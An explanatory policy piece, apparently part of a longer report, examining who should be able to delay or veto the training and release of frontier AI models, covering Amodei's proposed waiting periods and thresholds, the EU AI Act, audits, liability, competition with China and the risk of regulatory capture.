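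Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, as in the earlier example, the chance of finding it would be 19% with testing throughout Anthropic's own 14-day wait and 60% to 74% with 60 to 90 days of testing.

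Staff may accept a delayed release more easily than a decision not to release, because nobody has to give up on the model. But the model exists throughout the delay, and someone could steal it on the first day. A developer can avoid that risk only by not training the model, or by postponing training until the developer's security is good enough. This is a strong argument for making at least the decision about security before training, even though the developer can't yet test the model.

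### What outside authorities can do

An outside body didn't approve the training and needn't profit from the release, so it could correct for both sunk-cost bias and commercial incentives if it had good information and the power to act on it.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, are supposed to provide the information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, but thezvi reported that the companies had not granted all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators may still make it harder for executives to hide a mistake, which should weaken the pressure to persist if Kanodia and colleagues are right. But seeing a problem doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a launch.

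The European Union does have such a power under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had sales of $35 billion in the year to September, according to thezvi, so a 3% fine would be more than $1 billion. That is more than the $400 million that the company in the earlier example gained by breaking its promise. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission little power over the decision to train.

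Illinois has chosen independent audits. An auditor can expose a developer that breaks its own safety rules, which makes breaking them secretly riskier. But an audit doesn't by itself stop a release, and a developer with weak rules may pass easily.

Amodei proposes giving the US government more power than any of these bodies has. It could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also suggests controlling the pace of the whole industry, either by capping the computing that companies use for AI research or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards. He prefers the threshold because it directly rewards companies for making models safer, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026).

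The drawback of his preference is timing. A regulator can count computing before a run begins, but it can usually confirm a capability only once the model exists. By then the developer has spent the money and has a product to defend. The regulator could act earlier, on forecasts, if the law lets it block a run on evidence that may turn out to be wrong.

The level of the threshold also matters. An earlier confidential draft from Anthropic would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A regulator bound by that draft couldn't have stopped the company in the earlier example from releasing its model on the damage alone, because the model did exactly $1 billion of harm to outsiders.

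InfoCom reported that Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they followed the new rules. Liability gives a company a reason to refuse releases that fall below the regulator's threshold, but it works poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

Congress may consider such rules in 2027. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

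### Objections to giving others a veto

Trump has argued that strict rules could help China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A 90-day wait for each generation could use up a six-month lead in two generations if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would give American companies more time to be careful. This depends on how well the export controls work, and it wouldn't address competition between American companies unless the rules bind all of them.

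Other critics fear regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that the largest companies could afford the lawyers to shape the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei had not said how to keep the regulators in check.

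Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, claims that Anthropic and its associates would control all the relevant institutions, but its evidence is mostly about shared funding and personal ties, which doesn't establish control. Such ties could still matter even if everyone acted honestly, because people who feel close to the original decision-maker can take on that person's commitment. The same problem could arise in the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 if the companies' own staff run it.

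A regulator could also become committed to its own decisions. If an agency approves a training run and the model later fails its tests, blocking the release might make the approval look like a mistake. This is an inference from research on managers, but a government could guard against the risk at little expense by having different officials make the two decisions.

A veto could also seriously harm the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Regulators who block a useful model may never face the people it would have helped, but everyone will know if they approve one that causes a disaster. They may therefore have an incentive to refuse, just as companies have an incentive to release. This matters most before training, when forecasts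 will more often wrongly flag safe models as dangerous.

Some critics think Amodei's proposals would still allow too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban could settle the decision before training, if regulators could tell in advance which models it covered. Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objected that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. Without that explanation, Anthropic's promise is another stopping rule that lets the people who want to continue decide when it applies.
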